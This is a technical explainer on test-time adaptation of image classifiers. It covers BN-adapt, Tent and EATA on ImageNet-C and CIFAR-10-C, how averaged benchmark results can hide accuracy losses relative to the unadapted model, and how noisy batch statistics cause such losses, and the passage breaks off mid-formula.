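# Why Test-Time Adaptation Can Make Image Classifiers Less Accurate on Corrupted Images

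## What is test-time adaptation, and when does it count as a failure?

Test-time adaptation (TTA) is a family of techniques that update a trained model while it is in use, based on the unlabelled data it receives. For image classifiers, the usual aim is to recover accuracy lost when photographs are noisy, blurred, foggy or badly compressed. An adaptation method starts with the classifier as it was trained, called the source model, and adjusts some of the numbers inside the network as it processes batches of test images. The method usually has no access to the original training images.

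Test-time adaptation tries to repair large losses in accuracy. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) found that ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, correctly classified 76.1% of clean photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. When strong Gaussian noise (random speckle) is added to the same photographs, a ResNet-50 gets 2.2% right, according to *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* by Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022). Someone could collect and label corrupted photographs and retrain the classifier, but a camera in fog has to classify images in the meantime. Test-time adaptation is quick, but it has no labels to show whether an adjustment made the classifier better or worse, a risk that training with labels largely avoids.

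### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from two sets of artificially damaged photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the larger one, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 corruption algorithms to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Three add noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), four add blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), four are grouped as weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness), and four are grouped as digital (contrast changes, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each algorithm runs at five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). Each combination of corruption and severity is a condition, for a total of 75. All conditions use the same photographs, so a difference in accuracy between fog and frost comes from the damage rather than from harder pictures.

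CIFAR-10-C is made the same way from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are only 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes. Some papers, including *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation*, a survey by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), count 19 corruption types in these benchmarks. Researchers often use the extra four, one for each group, to tune settings before testing on the main 15.

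The small images are convenient, but an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), warned that scores on 32-by-32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones. Researchers still use both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (October 2026), for example, reports accuracy for each corruption on both sets, next to the scores of unadapted models.

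Two reporting practices can mislead a newcomer. The first is to report mean corruption error (mCE), which Hendrycks and Dietterich calculate by dividing a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, and averaging the 15 ratios. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% can be mistaken for an error rate, but its accuracy over all 75 conditions is 39.2%. The second is to report only severity 5, as Yu, Sheng and colleagues do in *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023). In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), Guha Majumdar and Saha found that their source model, a WideResNet-28-10, scored 86.90% on CIFAR-10-C at severity 1 and 56.49% at severity 5, so a method has far more lost accuracy to recover at severity 5.

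### Batch normalisation and BN-adapt

The simplest way to adapt a network exploits a component that many image classifiers contain already. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that rescales the signals passing through a network to a common range, which makes training faster. For a signal $x$ the layer computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

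where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that signal, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. These means and variances are the normalisation statistics. The scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ are ordinary weights that the network learns in training. An image network has one set of these four numbers for each channel (each feature detector in a layer), and it pools the statistics over all positions in the image and all images in the batch.

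During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch. At test time, it uses fixed values estimated from the training data. Ioffe and Szegedy designed it this way so that the output for an image would depend only on that image.

Corruption can make the stored statistics wrong. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2 and standard deviation of 2, and a clean image produces a signal of 4. The layer outputs $(4-2)/2 = 1$. If noise scales and shifts the whole channel so that noisy images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, the same image produces a signal of 8. With the stored statistics, the layer now outputs $(8-2)/2 = 3$, a value that later layers may rarely have received in training. With the noisy batch's statistics, it outputs $(8-5)/3 = 1$, as before.

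BN-adapt does exactly this replacement. It runs a batch of test images through the network, computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from that batch at each normalisation layer, normalises with them, and reads off the predictions. It leaves $\gamma$, $\beta$ and every other weight alone, and involves no optimisation at all. (Yu and colleagues list it as PredBN.) Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, studied a softer version as well, which blends old and new values:

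$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{source}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

with the same weights for the variance. Here $n$ is the number of test images and $N$ sets how much trust the stored value gets, as if it rested on $N$ images. At $N=0$ the formula reduces to plain replacement.

This simple method raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7% when it used statistics from all 50,000 images of each condition. At $N=0$, the adapted network needed around eight images to outperform the source model. However, an image's predicted label now depends on the other images in its batch, a dependence that Ioffe and Szegedy had prevented.

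### Entropy and Tent

Tent goes a step further and changes weights. Its guide is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. A classifier outputs a probability $p_c$ for each class $c$, and the entropy of that output is

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

With three classes, a confident prediction of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has terms of about 0.095, 0.150 and 0.150, which add up to an entropy of 0.39. An uncertain prediction of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has terms of about 0.367, 0.367 and 0.347, and its entropy is 1.08, close to the maximum for three classes ($\ln 3$, or 1.10). Entropy is zero when a single class has all the probability. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so a prediction that puts 0.90 on the wrong class and 0.05 on each of the others also has an entropy of 0.39.

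Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, chose entropy because on corrupted images low-entropy predictions tend to be right more often, and because entropy rises with the amount of corruption. Their algorithm throws away the stored normalisation statistics and then repeats four steps for each batch:

1. Run the images through the network, computing $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the batch, exactly as BN-adapt does.
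2. Output the predictions.
3. Compute the average entropy of those predictions, and its gradient with respect to every $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in the normalisation layers.
4. Move each $\gamma$ and $\beta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy.

All other weights stay fixed, and the adjustable ones make up less than 1% of the network. Each update comes after the prediction, so a batch's own gradient doesn't affect its predictions. The first batch gets the same predictions as with BN-adapt, the second is classified after one update, and each later batch after one more. Wang and colleagues saw that entropy has a trivial minimum, because for a single image the optimiser can put all probability on the class that is already most probable. They relied on averaging entropy over a batch, with weights shared across its images, to prevent this.

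Tent's result explains why the approach spread. Averaged over all conditions on ImageNet-C, Tent had an error of 44.0% while processing the images as a stream, compared with 49.9% for BN-adapt. The best rival that Wang and colleagues listed without extra image sources, a network trained on adversarially chosen noise, had an error of 50.2%, or 47.4% when combined with training on stylised images. Those rivals required special training on more than a million labelled photographs, whereas Tent used an ordinary trained network and needed one gradient per test image. Tent's figure holds up well as a claim about ImageNet-C in 2020, though later methods have achieved lower error.

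The same paper includes an early example of failure. When Wang and colleagues adapted a classifier trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) to photographs of house numbers (SVHN), its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### EATA

Tent gives every test image equal weight when it updates the model. Niu and colleagues suspected that some images produce harmful updates, and tested this in their 2022 paper by sorting test images by entropy. Adapting on low-entropy images improved accuracy more, and including very uncertain ones could reduce it. Their method, EATA, keeps Tent's adaptation loop and adds two filters and a penalty.

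The uncertainty filter drops any image whose entropy $H$ exceeds a threshold $E_0$. Niu and colleagues set $E_0 = 0.4 \ln C$, which is 0.4 times the maximum entropy for $C$ classes. With three classes the threshold is 0.44, so of the two predictions above, only the confident one would pass. Images that pass are weighted by $\exp(E_0 - H)$, so more confident predictions count more.

EATA's redundancy filter drops images that would repeat what the network has recently seen. It keeps a running average of the network's outputs on the images it has used, and skips a new image if the cosine similarity between that average and the image's predicted probabilities is too high. The cut-off is 0.05 for ImageNet and 0.4 for CIFAR-10, which needs a higher value because it has fewer classes. If the running average is spread evenly over $C$ classes, the similarity cannot be below $1/\sqrt{C}$, which is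 about 0.03 for 1,000 classes and 0.32 for ten. With the ImageNet cut-off, EATA would skip nearly every CIFAR-10 image.

The penalty discourages the network from leaving its source weights. With it the full objective is

$$S(x)\,H(x) + \lambda \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{source}})^2$$

where $S(x)$ is the image's weight after both filters (zero if either drops it), the $\theta_i$ are the adjustable $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength, 2,000 for ImageNet and 1 for CIFAR-10. Each $\omega_i$ estimates how strongly the network's output on clean images depends on that parameter, so that EATA holds the important ones more tightly. To compute it, Niu and colleagues ran 2,000 unlabelled clean images through the source model and treated its own predictions as if they were true labels. This is a small departure from using nothing but the incoming stream.

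On Gaussian noise at severity 5, the uncertainty filter alone lowered ResNet-50's error from Tent's 71.6% to 65.7%. Adding the redundancy filter lowered it to 65.0%, but the main benefit was less computation, as the number of images that needed a gradient fell from 26,694 to 19,121. The penalty adds little on corrupted images and is meant to protect accuracy on clean ones, which Tent reduces. Without the penalty, the method is called ETA.

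### When the source weights come back

Tent and EATA carry their changes from batch to batch, so the user must decide when, if ever, to restore the source weights. Niu and colleagues tested Tent under three protocols. The first, which they call episodic, restores the weights after each batch, so neither benefit nor damage builds up. The second restores them after all 50,000 images of one condition, before the next condition starts. The third, which the literature calls lifelong or continual adaptation, never restores them, even when the corruption changes.

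Benchmarks traditionally restore the model for each condition, and the survey by Wang, Luo and colleagues includes this in its definition of online adaptation. This requires knowing when the corruption changes. Partly for that reason, *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) considers the convention of little relevance to real deployment, and it tests methods on streams of 7.5 million images instead. Restoring the model makes no difference for BN-adapt as long as the method takes its statistics from the current batch alone, because it then carries nothing forward.

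It matters a great deal for Tent. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5, converted from the error rates that Niu and colleagues published in 2022. The last column is the plain average of their 15 figures.

| Method | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Glass blur | Mean of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 2.2% | 17.9% | 9.8% | 18.0% |
| BN-adapt | 15.5% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 33.5% |
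| Tent, restored after each batch | 14.6% | 14.5% | 14.6% | 30.6% |
| Tent, restored for each condition | 28.4% | 28.2% | 27.3% | 42.6% |
| EATA, restored for each condition | 35.0% | 33.7% | 33.4% | 47.8% |

When Niu and colleagues never reset the model, Tent's accuracy fell rapidly after the first three corruption types and eventually reached zero. Tent can therefore work or fail on the same network depending on the test protocol, so a claim about either result is hard to use without knowing the protocol.

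### Regression and collapse

Whether adaptation failed is a question about a difference:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy}_{\text{adapted}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{source}}$$

with both accuracies measured on the same images. If $\Delta$ is below zero the result is a regression: leaving the model alone would have given more correct answers. In a stream, the adapted accuracy normally counts predictions as they come out, so it averages over many successive states of the network and says little about the last one.

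Regressions vary widely in size. At the mildest brightness change in CIFAR-10-C, Guha Majumdar and Saha found a $\Delta$ of −1.14 percentage points for Tent, a net increase of 114 mistakes over 10,000 images. At severity 5, Yu and colleagues found that T3A, a method that adjusts only the final classifier, was 0.08 points less accurate than the source model on ImageNet-C and 15.8 points less accurate on CIFAR-100-C, the hundred-class version of CIFAR-10-C. Both count as regressions, though only the larger would worry most users.

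Judging whether adaptation failed requires a comparison with the source model. Methods such as Tent build on BN-adapt, so researchers naturally compare them with it. That comparison shows what the extra gradient step contributed, but not whether adapting was better than using the source model unchanged. In the table, Tent restored after each batch trails BN-adapt by about five and a half points on defocus blur and by nearly as much on glass blur. But compared with the source model, it is 3.4 points worse on defocus blur and 4.8 points better on glass blur.

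Comparing a method only with BN-adapt can also hide a failure, because BN-adapt is sometimes less accurate than the source model. Schneider and colleagues found this for a very large network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, whose mCE worsened from 45.7% to 47.3% when they replaced its normalization statistics. A new method that scored 46.5% on that network would beat BN-adapt and still be worse than no adaptation.

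Collapse is a more specific failure in which the network assigns nearly all images to one class or a few. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) observed it in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* when they ran Tent on images with Gaussian noise. They used a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which does not pool statistics across images. Adaptation went well at severity 3, but at severity 5 the network drifted towards giving every image the same label. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) still treats collapse as a problem to solve.

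Press and colleagues use the word "collapse" differently. They say a model has collapsed as soon as its accuracy falls below that of the non-adapting model, which is called regression above. On one of their long streams, they count EATA on a vision transformer (a newer type of network) as collapsed because it averaged 38.5% accuracy, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model. That is still far above the roughly 0.1% a network would score by giving every ImageNet picture the same label. Conversely, a model can collapse late in a stream and still show a positive $\Delta$ for the whole stream if it gained enough accuracy before then.

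## How often does adaptation lose to the source model, and how do averages hide it?

In August 2026, Guha Majumdar and Saha compared three adaptation methods with the source model on all 75 conditions in CIFAR-10-C. Each method was less accurate than the source model on six or seven conditions, or 8 to 9% of them. Averaged over the whole benchmark, the same methods gained 12 to 13 percentage points, so the average alone gives no sign of these losses.

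### The full grid

Guha Majumdar and Saha's source model is a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 unusually wide layers. It was trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images and is available from RobustBench, a public collection of trained models. They ran BN-adapt, Tent and their own version of EATA on the 10,000 images of each condition, in batches of 200 and in the same order for every method. Each method started each condition with a fresh copy of the source model, so damage from adapting to fog could not affect the results on frost. Within a condition, changes carried over from one batch to the next, and Tent made one update per batch, 50 in total.

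The accuracies below are means over the 15 corruption types. The last column breaks down their list of regressions by severity.

| Severity | Source model | BN-adapt | Tent | EATA | Regressions among 15 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90% | 90.37% | 90.87% | 90.41% | 4 for each method |
| 2 | 81.34% | 88.33% | 89.12% | 88.39% | 1 for Tent, 2 for BN-adapt and EATA |
| 3 | 74.92% | 86.50% | 87.55% | 86.55% | 1 for each method |
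| 4 | 67.64% | 83.38% | 84.79% | 83.48% | none |
| 5 | 56.49% | 79.56% | 81.42% | 79.69% | none |

All three methods lost to the source model on brightness at severities 1, 2 and 3, and on fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. BN-adapt and EATA also lost on fog at severity 2, but Tent did not. The source model already classified at least 90% of the images correctly in each of these conditions. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports 94.77% accuracy for a public WideResNet-28-10 on clean CIFAR-10 images, so these corruptions can have lowered the network's accuracy by only a few points, which left very little for adaptation to recover.

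The harm rate, meaning the share of conditions with a regression, is therefore 8.0% for Tent and 9.3% for the other two. These rates depend heavily on the mix of severities. The harm rate is 4 in 15, or 27%, at severity 1 and zero at severities 4 and 5. The 27% figure is more relevant to someone whose camera mostly produces mild damage.

The paper gives exact figures for only one case in which adaptation lost to the source model, and the losses there were small. On brightness at severity 1, Tent was 1.14 points less accurate than the source model, EATA 0.89 and BN-adapt 0.79. Tent replaces the normalisation statistics, as BN-adapt does, and then minimises entropy, so roughly 0.79 points of its loss probably come from the first step and the other 0.35 from the second. On fog at severity 2, replacing the statistics pushed accuracy below the source model's, but minimising entropy raised it back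 above.

The gains are much larger. Over all 75 conditions, Tent gained 13.29 points on average, EATA 12.25 and BN-adapt 12.17. The source model did worst on impulse noise at severity 5, where it got 27.08% right and Tent got 66.96%.

Guha Majumdar and Saha report 95% intervals of 10.28 to 16.29 points for Tent's mean gain and 9.40 to 15.10 for BN-adapt's. They decline to rank the methods because the intervals overlap so much, which seems too cautious. The intervals are wide mostly because gains vary so much across conditions, and they vary in much the same way for every method. Tent's accuracy differed from EATA's by an average of 1.08 points per condition when the sign of each difference is ignored, and by 1.04 points when it is kept. These averages can be this close only if Tent was ahead in almost every condition or trailed very slightly where it was behind. On this network, Tent was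 better than EATA, at least the version they ran.

### Could a one-point loss be chance?

An accuracy measured on 10,000 images has some sampling error, because a different 10,000 images would give a slightly different figure. For an accuracy $a$ on $n$ images the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0024$$

or 0.24 percentage points when accuracy is near 94%. A regression is a difference between two accuracies, though, and both models classify the same images. Images that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. If adaptation breaks $b$ correct predictions and repairs $c$ wrong ones, the difference is $(c-b)/n$, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$.

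For Tent on mild brightness, $b-c$ is 114. If Tent broke 307 predictions and repaired 193, the standard error is about 0.22 points, and the loss is five times as large. The standard error is largest if the two models never misclassify the same image. With a source model at 94% accuracy, that means 600 errors by the source model and 714 by Tent, which raises the standard error to 0.36 points. The loss is still more than three times that, so chance in the selection of photographs is unlikely to explain it.

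The remaining regressions are harder to judge because the paper shows them as colours on a heat map. A loss of 0.1 points on 10,000 images would be indistinguishable from no change, so some of the six or seven could be ties that came out as losses by chance. The three brightness results also use the same 10,000 photographs, so they are not independent. But all three methods lost on the same six conditions, which is consistent with a small but real effect of the step they share.

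### EATA with ImageNet settings

EATA's accuracy in this grid differed from BN-adapt's by only 0.09 points per condition on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha conclude that filtering out unreliable images can restrict adaptation so much that EATA behaves like BN-adapt, but their settings suggest a simpler explanation.

They set the cut-off of EATA's redundancy filter to its ImageNet value, 0.05, which would block nearly every CIFAR-10 image. An image could pass only if its predicted class had hardly appeared in the running average of earlier predictions. The first batch has no average to compare with, so it can still trigger an update, which may be why EATA was not quite identical to BN-adapt.

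The penalty for moving away from the source weights was also set to its ImageNet value, 2,000 times the value intended for CIFAR-10. Either setting could have almost stopped the method from adapting, and only a rerun could separate their effects.

EATA behaved differently in its original CIFAR-10-C test. Niu and colleagues adapted a smaller network, ResNet-26, and EATA used an average of 8,153 of the 10,000 images for its updates. Its mean error over the 75 conditions was 19.7%, compared with 20.2% for Tent and 28.4% for the source model. The seven regressions in the 2026 grid are therefore weak evidence about how EATA performs with its intended settings. The original paper doesn't show how many conditions had higher error with EATA than with the source model, because it reports its CIFAR-10-C result only as a single average over all 75.

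Guha Majumdar and Saha also acknowledge that they tested only one network on one dataset and kept no record of individual predictions, so it is unknown how many correct predictions became wrong and how many wrong ones became correct. The grid is good evidence that a large average gain can hide regressions, but its 8% figure should not be applied to other networks.

### Where the losses go

Averages hide adaptation's losses on this benchmark because it gains far more points on noise than it loses on brightness. The three noise types make up a fifth of the 75 conditions but account for 42% of Tent's total gain, with a mean gain of 27.95 points. The mean gain was 15.42 points on blur, 8.37 on digital corruptions and 5.10 on weather, even though weather includes four of Tent's six regressions. If all six regressions were as large as the one on mild brightness, together they would lower the mean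 over the 75 conditions by 0.09 points. The gain on impulse noise at severity 5 alone would be almost six times their combined loss.

Many papers either never test mild conditions or leave them out of the main results. *Improving Test-Time Adaptation via Shift-agnostic Weight Regularization and Nearest Source Prototypes* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports CIFAR-10-C results at severity 5 for what appears to be the same WideResNet-28-10 as in the 2026 grid. Its mean accuracies for the source model and for Tent match the grid's to the second decimal. In its table, Tent improves on the source model for all 15 corruptions, including brightness, where error falls from 9.3% to 7.9%. The table does not include the three milder levels of brightness at which Tent makes the same network worse.

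Reporting results in ways that can hide losses on mild corruption goes back to the first Tent paper. Wang and colleagues averaged their CIFAR results over corruption types at severity 5, and their ImageNet-C results for each corruption over all five severities. The CIFAR average omits mildly corrupted images, and the ImageNet-C average can hide a loss at severity 1 behind a gain at severity 5. Niu and colleagues reported severity 5 in the main text and severities 1 to 4 in a supplement. As recently as October 2026, *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* reported its headline gain, 13.3 points for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100-C, at severity 5. There is a reasonable case for focusing on severity 5, since severe corruption is where help is most needed and where methods differ most. But results at that severity can't show whether adaptation is safe to leave on when images are clean or only mildly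 corrupted.

Early gains can offset later losses in the average over a long stream. Press and colleagues ran CoTTA, a method that learns from a slowly changing copy of the model, on the 15 severity-5 corruptions of ImageNet-C one after another, 750,000 images in all. CoTTA averaged 34.0% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for the source ResNet-50. Its accuracy was clearly falling, but it still ended above the source model's. On streams ten times as long, CoTTA was less accurate on average than the source model. On the easiest of these, it averaged 14.9%, compared with 34.1% for the source model.

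A running average can hide a long period of losses to the source model. If a method is 16 points more accurate than the source model for the first 750,000 images and 16 points less accurate after that, its average gain stays positive until image 1,500,000, even though the original weights would have been more accurate throughout the second 750,000 images.

An average over several benchmarks can hide severe failures on some of them. Press and colleagues tested ETA, which is EATA without the weight penalty, on five sets of image streams, including three in which the corruption keeps changing. Across the five sets, ETA averaged 25.8% accuracy and the source model 20.5%. But on the set of medium difficulty, ETA got only 1.1% right, compared with 17.3% for the source model. It also lost on the hardest set, 0.23% to 1.5%. ETA's average was still higher because it gained so much on the other three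 sets, by as much as 25.8 points. Those gains don't help someone whose images resemble the medium set, where ETA misclassified about 99 of every 100 images.

### Regressions on other networks

The losses in the 2026 grid were confined to mild corruption, but those in other tables were not. The next table lists results in which a method improved the mean but still lost to the source model on at least one corruption.

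| Method and network | Test images | Mean accuracy, source → adapted | A corruption it lost on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | 70.9% → 86.0% | brightness, 93.0% → 91.8% |
| Tent, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100-C, severity 5 | 39.7% → 60.5% | brightness, 71.1% → 69.9% |
| BATCLIP, CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 23.1% → 27.3% | defocus blur, 28.3% → 22.5% |
| ZERO, CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-C-bar, severity 5 | 32.1% → 32.7% | sparkles, 50.0% → 45.8% |
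| Tent, ViT-Large | ImageNet-C, 512 images per corruption | 61.1% → 61.6% | fog, 62.6% → 62.2% |

The ResNet-50 rows come from Choi and colleagues, converted from error rates. In both, Tent lowered accuracy on one corruption of 15 and raised it on the other 14. The drop on brightness is about as large as the one on WideResNet-28-10, but it happened at severity 5, the highest level. Even at that level, the ResNet-50 source model classified 93.0% of the brightened CIFAR-10-C images correctly. For these two networks, high source accuracy seems a better warning sign than low severity. The CIFAR-100-C row weakens the case for that sign, because the source model there classified only 71.1% of the brightened images correctly, though brightness was still its best corruption.

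The rows for BATCLIP and ZERO involve CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, which classifies a photograph by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". In *Uniformity First*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025) tested ten ways of improving CLIP, including a method of their own. BATCLIP, which updates both the part that processes images and the part that processes text, raised mean accuracy on ImageNet-C by 4.2 points but lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on defocus blur and 4.9 on brightness. These losses are several times larger than any printed for the 2026 grid. The defocus loss occurred even though the source model was right on barely a quarter of those images, which left plenty of room for improvement.

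ZERO is the clearest example of a misleading average. It takes a vote over the model's predictions for several altered copies of an image and leaves the weights unchanged, so it isn't adaptation in the narrow sense used above, though Adachi and colleagues include it among their test-time methods. On ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, ZERO gained 0.6 points over the source model on average but did worse than it on five of the ten.

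Some methods avoid losing accuracy on clean or mildly corrupted images. Adachi and colleagues' own method, UnInfo, improved accuracy at every severity of ImageNet-C and raised accuracy on clean photographs from 66.97% to 67.82%. The figure for each severity is an average over 15 corruptions and could hide a loss on some of them, but at severity 5 the paper reports a gain on every corruption. Wang and colleagues likewise found that Tent did not raise the error on uncorrupted ImageNet photographs.

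The ViT-Large row, from *NEO* (2025), is much weaker evidence. Each figure comes from 512 images, so a loss of 0.4 points is about two images. The 95% interval around Tent's fog accuracy is ±1.0 point. Five other methods in the same test also fell below the unadapted model on fog, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. This agreement may point to a real effect, but the methods all started from the same network and adapted to the same kind of images, so chance could easily have lowered their accuracy together.

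*Technical note on: Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry* (2026) reports CIFAR-10-C results for milder fog, at severities 2 and 3, averaged over three runs. With a ResNet-50, the unadapted accuracy at severity 2 was 73.5%. T3A, which adjusts only the final classifier, scored 72.0%, and LAME, which corrects the output probabilities without changing the network, scored 72.3%. At severity 3, both were within 0.2 points of the unadapted model. These ResNet-50 results resemble the 2026 grid in that the larger losses were on the milder images. With CLIP, however, T3A gained 1.8 points at severity 2 and lost 0.2 at severity 3.

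*CAMA* (2026) provides the sharpest contrast. It tracks Tent and CLIP on CIFAR-10-C as Gaussian noise increases from severity 0 (clean images) to severity 5. Tent is less accurate than the unadapted model from severity 2 upward. On the WideResNet-28-10, however, Gaussian noise is in the category where Tent gained most. At high severity, the same method can therefore be most useful or most harmful on the same kind of image, depending on the network.

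The order of the images also matters, even for a network that Tent usually helps. Niu and colleagues mixed the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C into one stream and adapted a ResNet-50 to it. Tent was more accurate than the source model at severity 3 (41.5% against 39.8%) but much less accurate at severity 5 (2.3% against 18.0%). When they tested each corruption separately at severity 5, Tent beat the source model on all 15.

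No single harm rate can capture how the harm varies with corruption severity. On mildly corrupted images, Tent's reported losses are around one point, which a user might accept for gains elsewhere. On severely corrupted images, a failure can erase most of the source model's accuracy. A test that covers only one end of the severity scale may miss a given network's problem.

### How common must severe corruption be?

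A benchmark gives each of its 75 conditions equal weight, so two fifths of its images have severity 4 or 5, and none are clean. A rooftop camera records a different mix, so whether adaptation improves accuracy there depends on how often severe corruption occurs.

Suppose adaptation loses $L$ points on mild images and gains $G$ points on severe ones, and a share $p$ of all images is severe. The overall change in accuracy is

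$$\Delta = pG - (1-p)L$$

which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

If adaptation lowers accuracy by 1 point on mild images and raises it by 25 points on severe ones, it improves overall accuracy only when more than $1/26$ of the images, or about 3.8%, are severe. If 200 of 10,000 images are severe, adaptation gets 50 more of those right and 98 more of the mild ones wrong, a net loss of 48 correct answers. If 1,000 are severe, it gets 250 more right and 90 more wrong, a net gain of 160.

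These round numbers are close to measured ones. In the 2026 grid, Tent lost 1.14 points on mild brightness and gained an average of 24.93 points at severity 5, which gives a threshold of 4.4%. This threshold fits a camera whose ordinary pictures are slightly too bright but otherwise clean. It is pessimistic for mild images as a whole, because Tent gained an average of 3.97 points at severity 1. The threshold rises quickly as the gain on severe images shrinks. If they improve by only 5 points, about the average for weather in that grid, more than one image in six has to be severe for adaptation to raise overall accuracy.

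The sum also treats the two groups separately, as the benchmark does, with a fresh model for each. In a real stream, a model might adapt to heavy noise at night and then classify clear images in the morning with the altered weights. The loss on mild images could then be larger than 1 point, and the right value of $L$ can't be found from results that use a fresh model for each condition. The formula also weights all errors equally. If errors on severe images have worse consequences than errors on mild ones, the threshold at which adaptation is worthwhile falls below 4%. If a person checks every severe image, the threshold is higher.

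### What a report should contain

A paper on adaptation should report the difference from the source model for every condition, including a row for clean images. Numbers are better than colours because readers can't tell a loss of 0.1 points from a loss of 1 point by shades near the middle of a colour scale. Readers can also quickly work out the sampling error if the paper lists the counts of broken and repaired predictions beside each difference.

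The harm rate is a useful summary of such a table if it is broken down by severity. It counts a loss of 0.1 points the same as a loss of 16, so a report should also give the worst loss and the condition where it occurred. The worst accuracy can't replace the worst loss, because the two can occur in different conditions. In the 2026 grid, Guha Majumdar and Saha found that adaptation helped enormously in the condition with the lowest source accuracy, while the printed drop in accuracy was on images that the adapted model still classified well.

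For any method that carries changes forward, a report should also plot accuracy over time, in windows of perhaps a few thousand images, alongside the source model's accuracy on the same windows. Some corruptions are harder than others, so a fall in the adapted model's accuracy may only mean that the stream has moved from fog to noise. A shrinking lead over the source model is the warning sign, and it can be visible long before the average lead over the whole stream turns negative.

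## How can updating the normalisation statistics lower accuracy?

BN-adapt and Tent both discard the stored means and variances, and that step probably caused 0.79 of the 1.14 points that Tent lost on mild brightness. The stored values summarise a whole training set, which for an ImageNet network means more than a million photographs. Their replacements come from a single batch of perhaps 64 or 200, so they are noisier. Replacing the stored values still helps if a corruption has moved the signals so far that they are less accurate than the noisy estimates. If the signals have moved little, the replacement adds noise without correcting much.

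There is good evidence that shifted statistics matter. Schneider and colleagues measured the distance between a ResNet-50's stored statistics and those of corrupted ImageNet images. Within a family of corruptions such as noise, error rose almost linearly with that distance. They argue that because BN-adapt changes no weights, it could help only if the features the network relies on had survived the corruption. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently found a large benefit from the same step. On clean ImageNet photographs, though, Schneider and colleagues found no improvement at any batch size. Larger batches only brought accuracy closer to what the stored statistics already gave.

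### The error of a batch mean

If a channel's signal has standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $n$ independent values typically misses the true mean by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is $0.07\sigma$ for 200 values, $0.18\sigma$ for 32 and $0.50\sigma$ for 4.

Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and both are correct because the images are clean. A signal of 4 should then be normalised to $(4-2)/2 = 1$. A batch mean estimated from four values has a typical error of 1, so it could easily be 3, which would halve the output to 0.5. With 200 values, the typical error is 0.14, and a mean that much too high would give an output of about 0.93. Every image in the batch gets the same wrong offset, and each normalisation layer adds another.

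The variance computed from $n$ values is also too low on average, at $(n-1)/n$ of the true variance, or three quarters of it when $n$ is 4. With one value, the variance is zero and the mean equals the value itself, so the layer outputs the same number whatever the image shows.

A convolutional network rarely reaches that extreme, because each image supplies one value per position, and a late layer of ResNet-50 has 49 positions for a standard-sized photograph. But those 49 values are far from independent. If a channel responds to fur and a dog fills the frame, nearly all of them are high, so their mean is high, and subtracting it removes the evidence that the picture contains fur. A single image is the hardest case because there are no other images to supply a baseline.

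The blend that Schneider and colleagues proposed, in which a larger $N$ gives the stored statistics more weight, is a compromise between outdated values and noisy ones. If the true mean has moved by $d$, the expected squared error of the blended mean is

$$\left(\frac{N}{N+n}\right)^2 d^2 + \left(\frac{n}{N+n}\right)^2 \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

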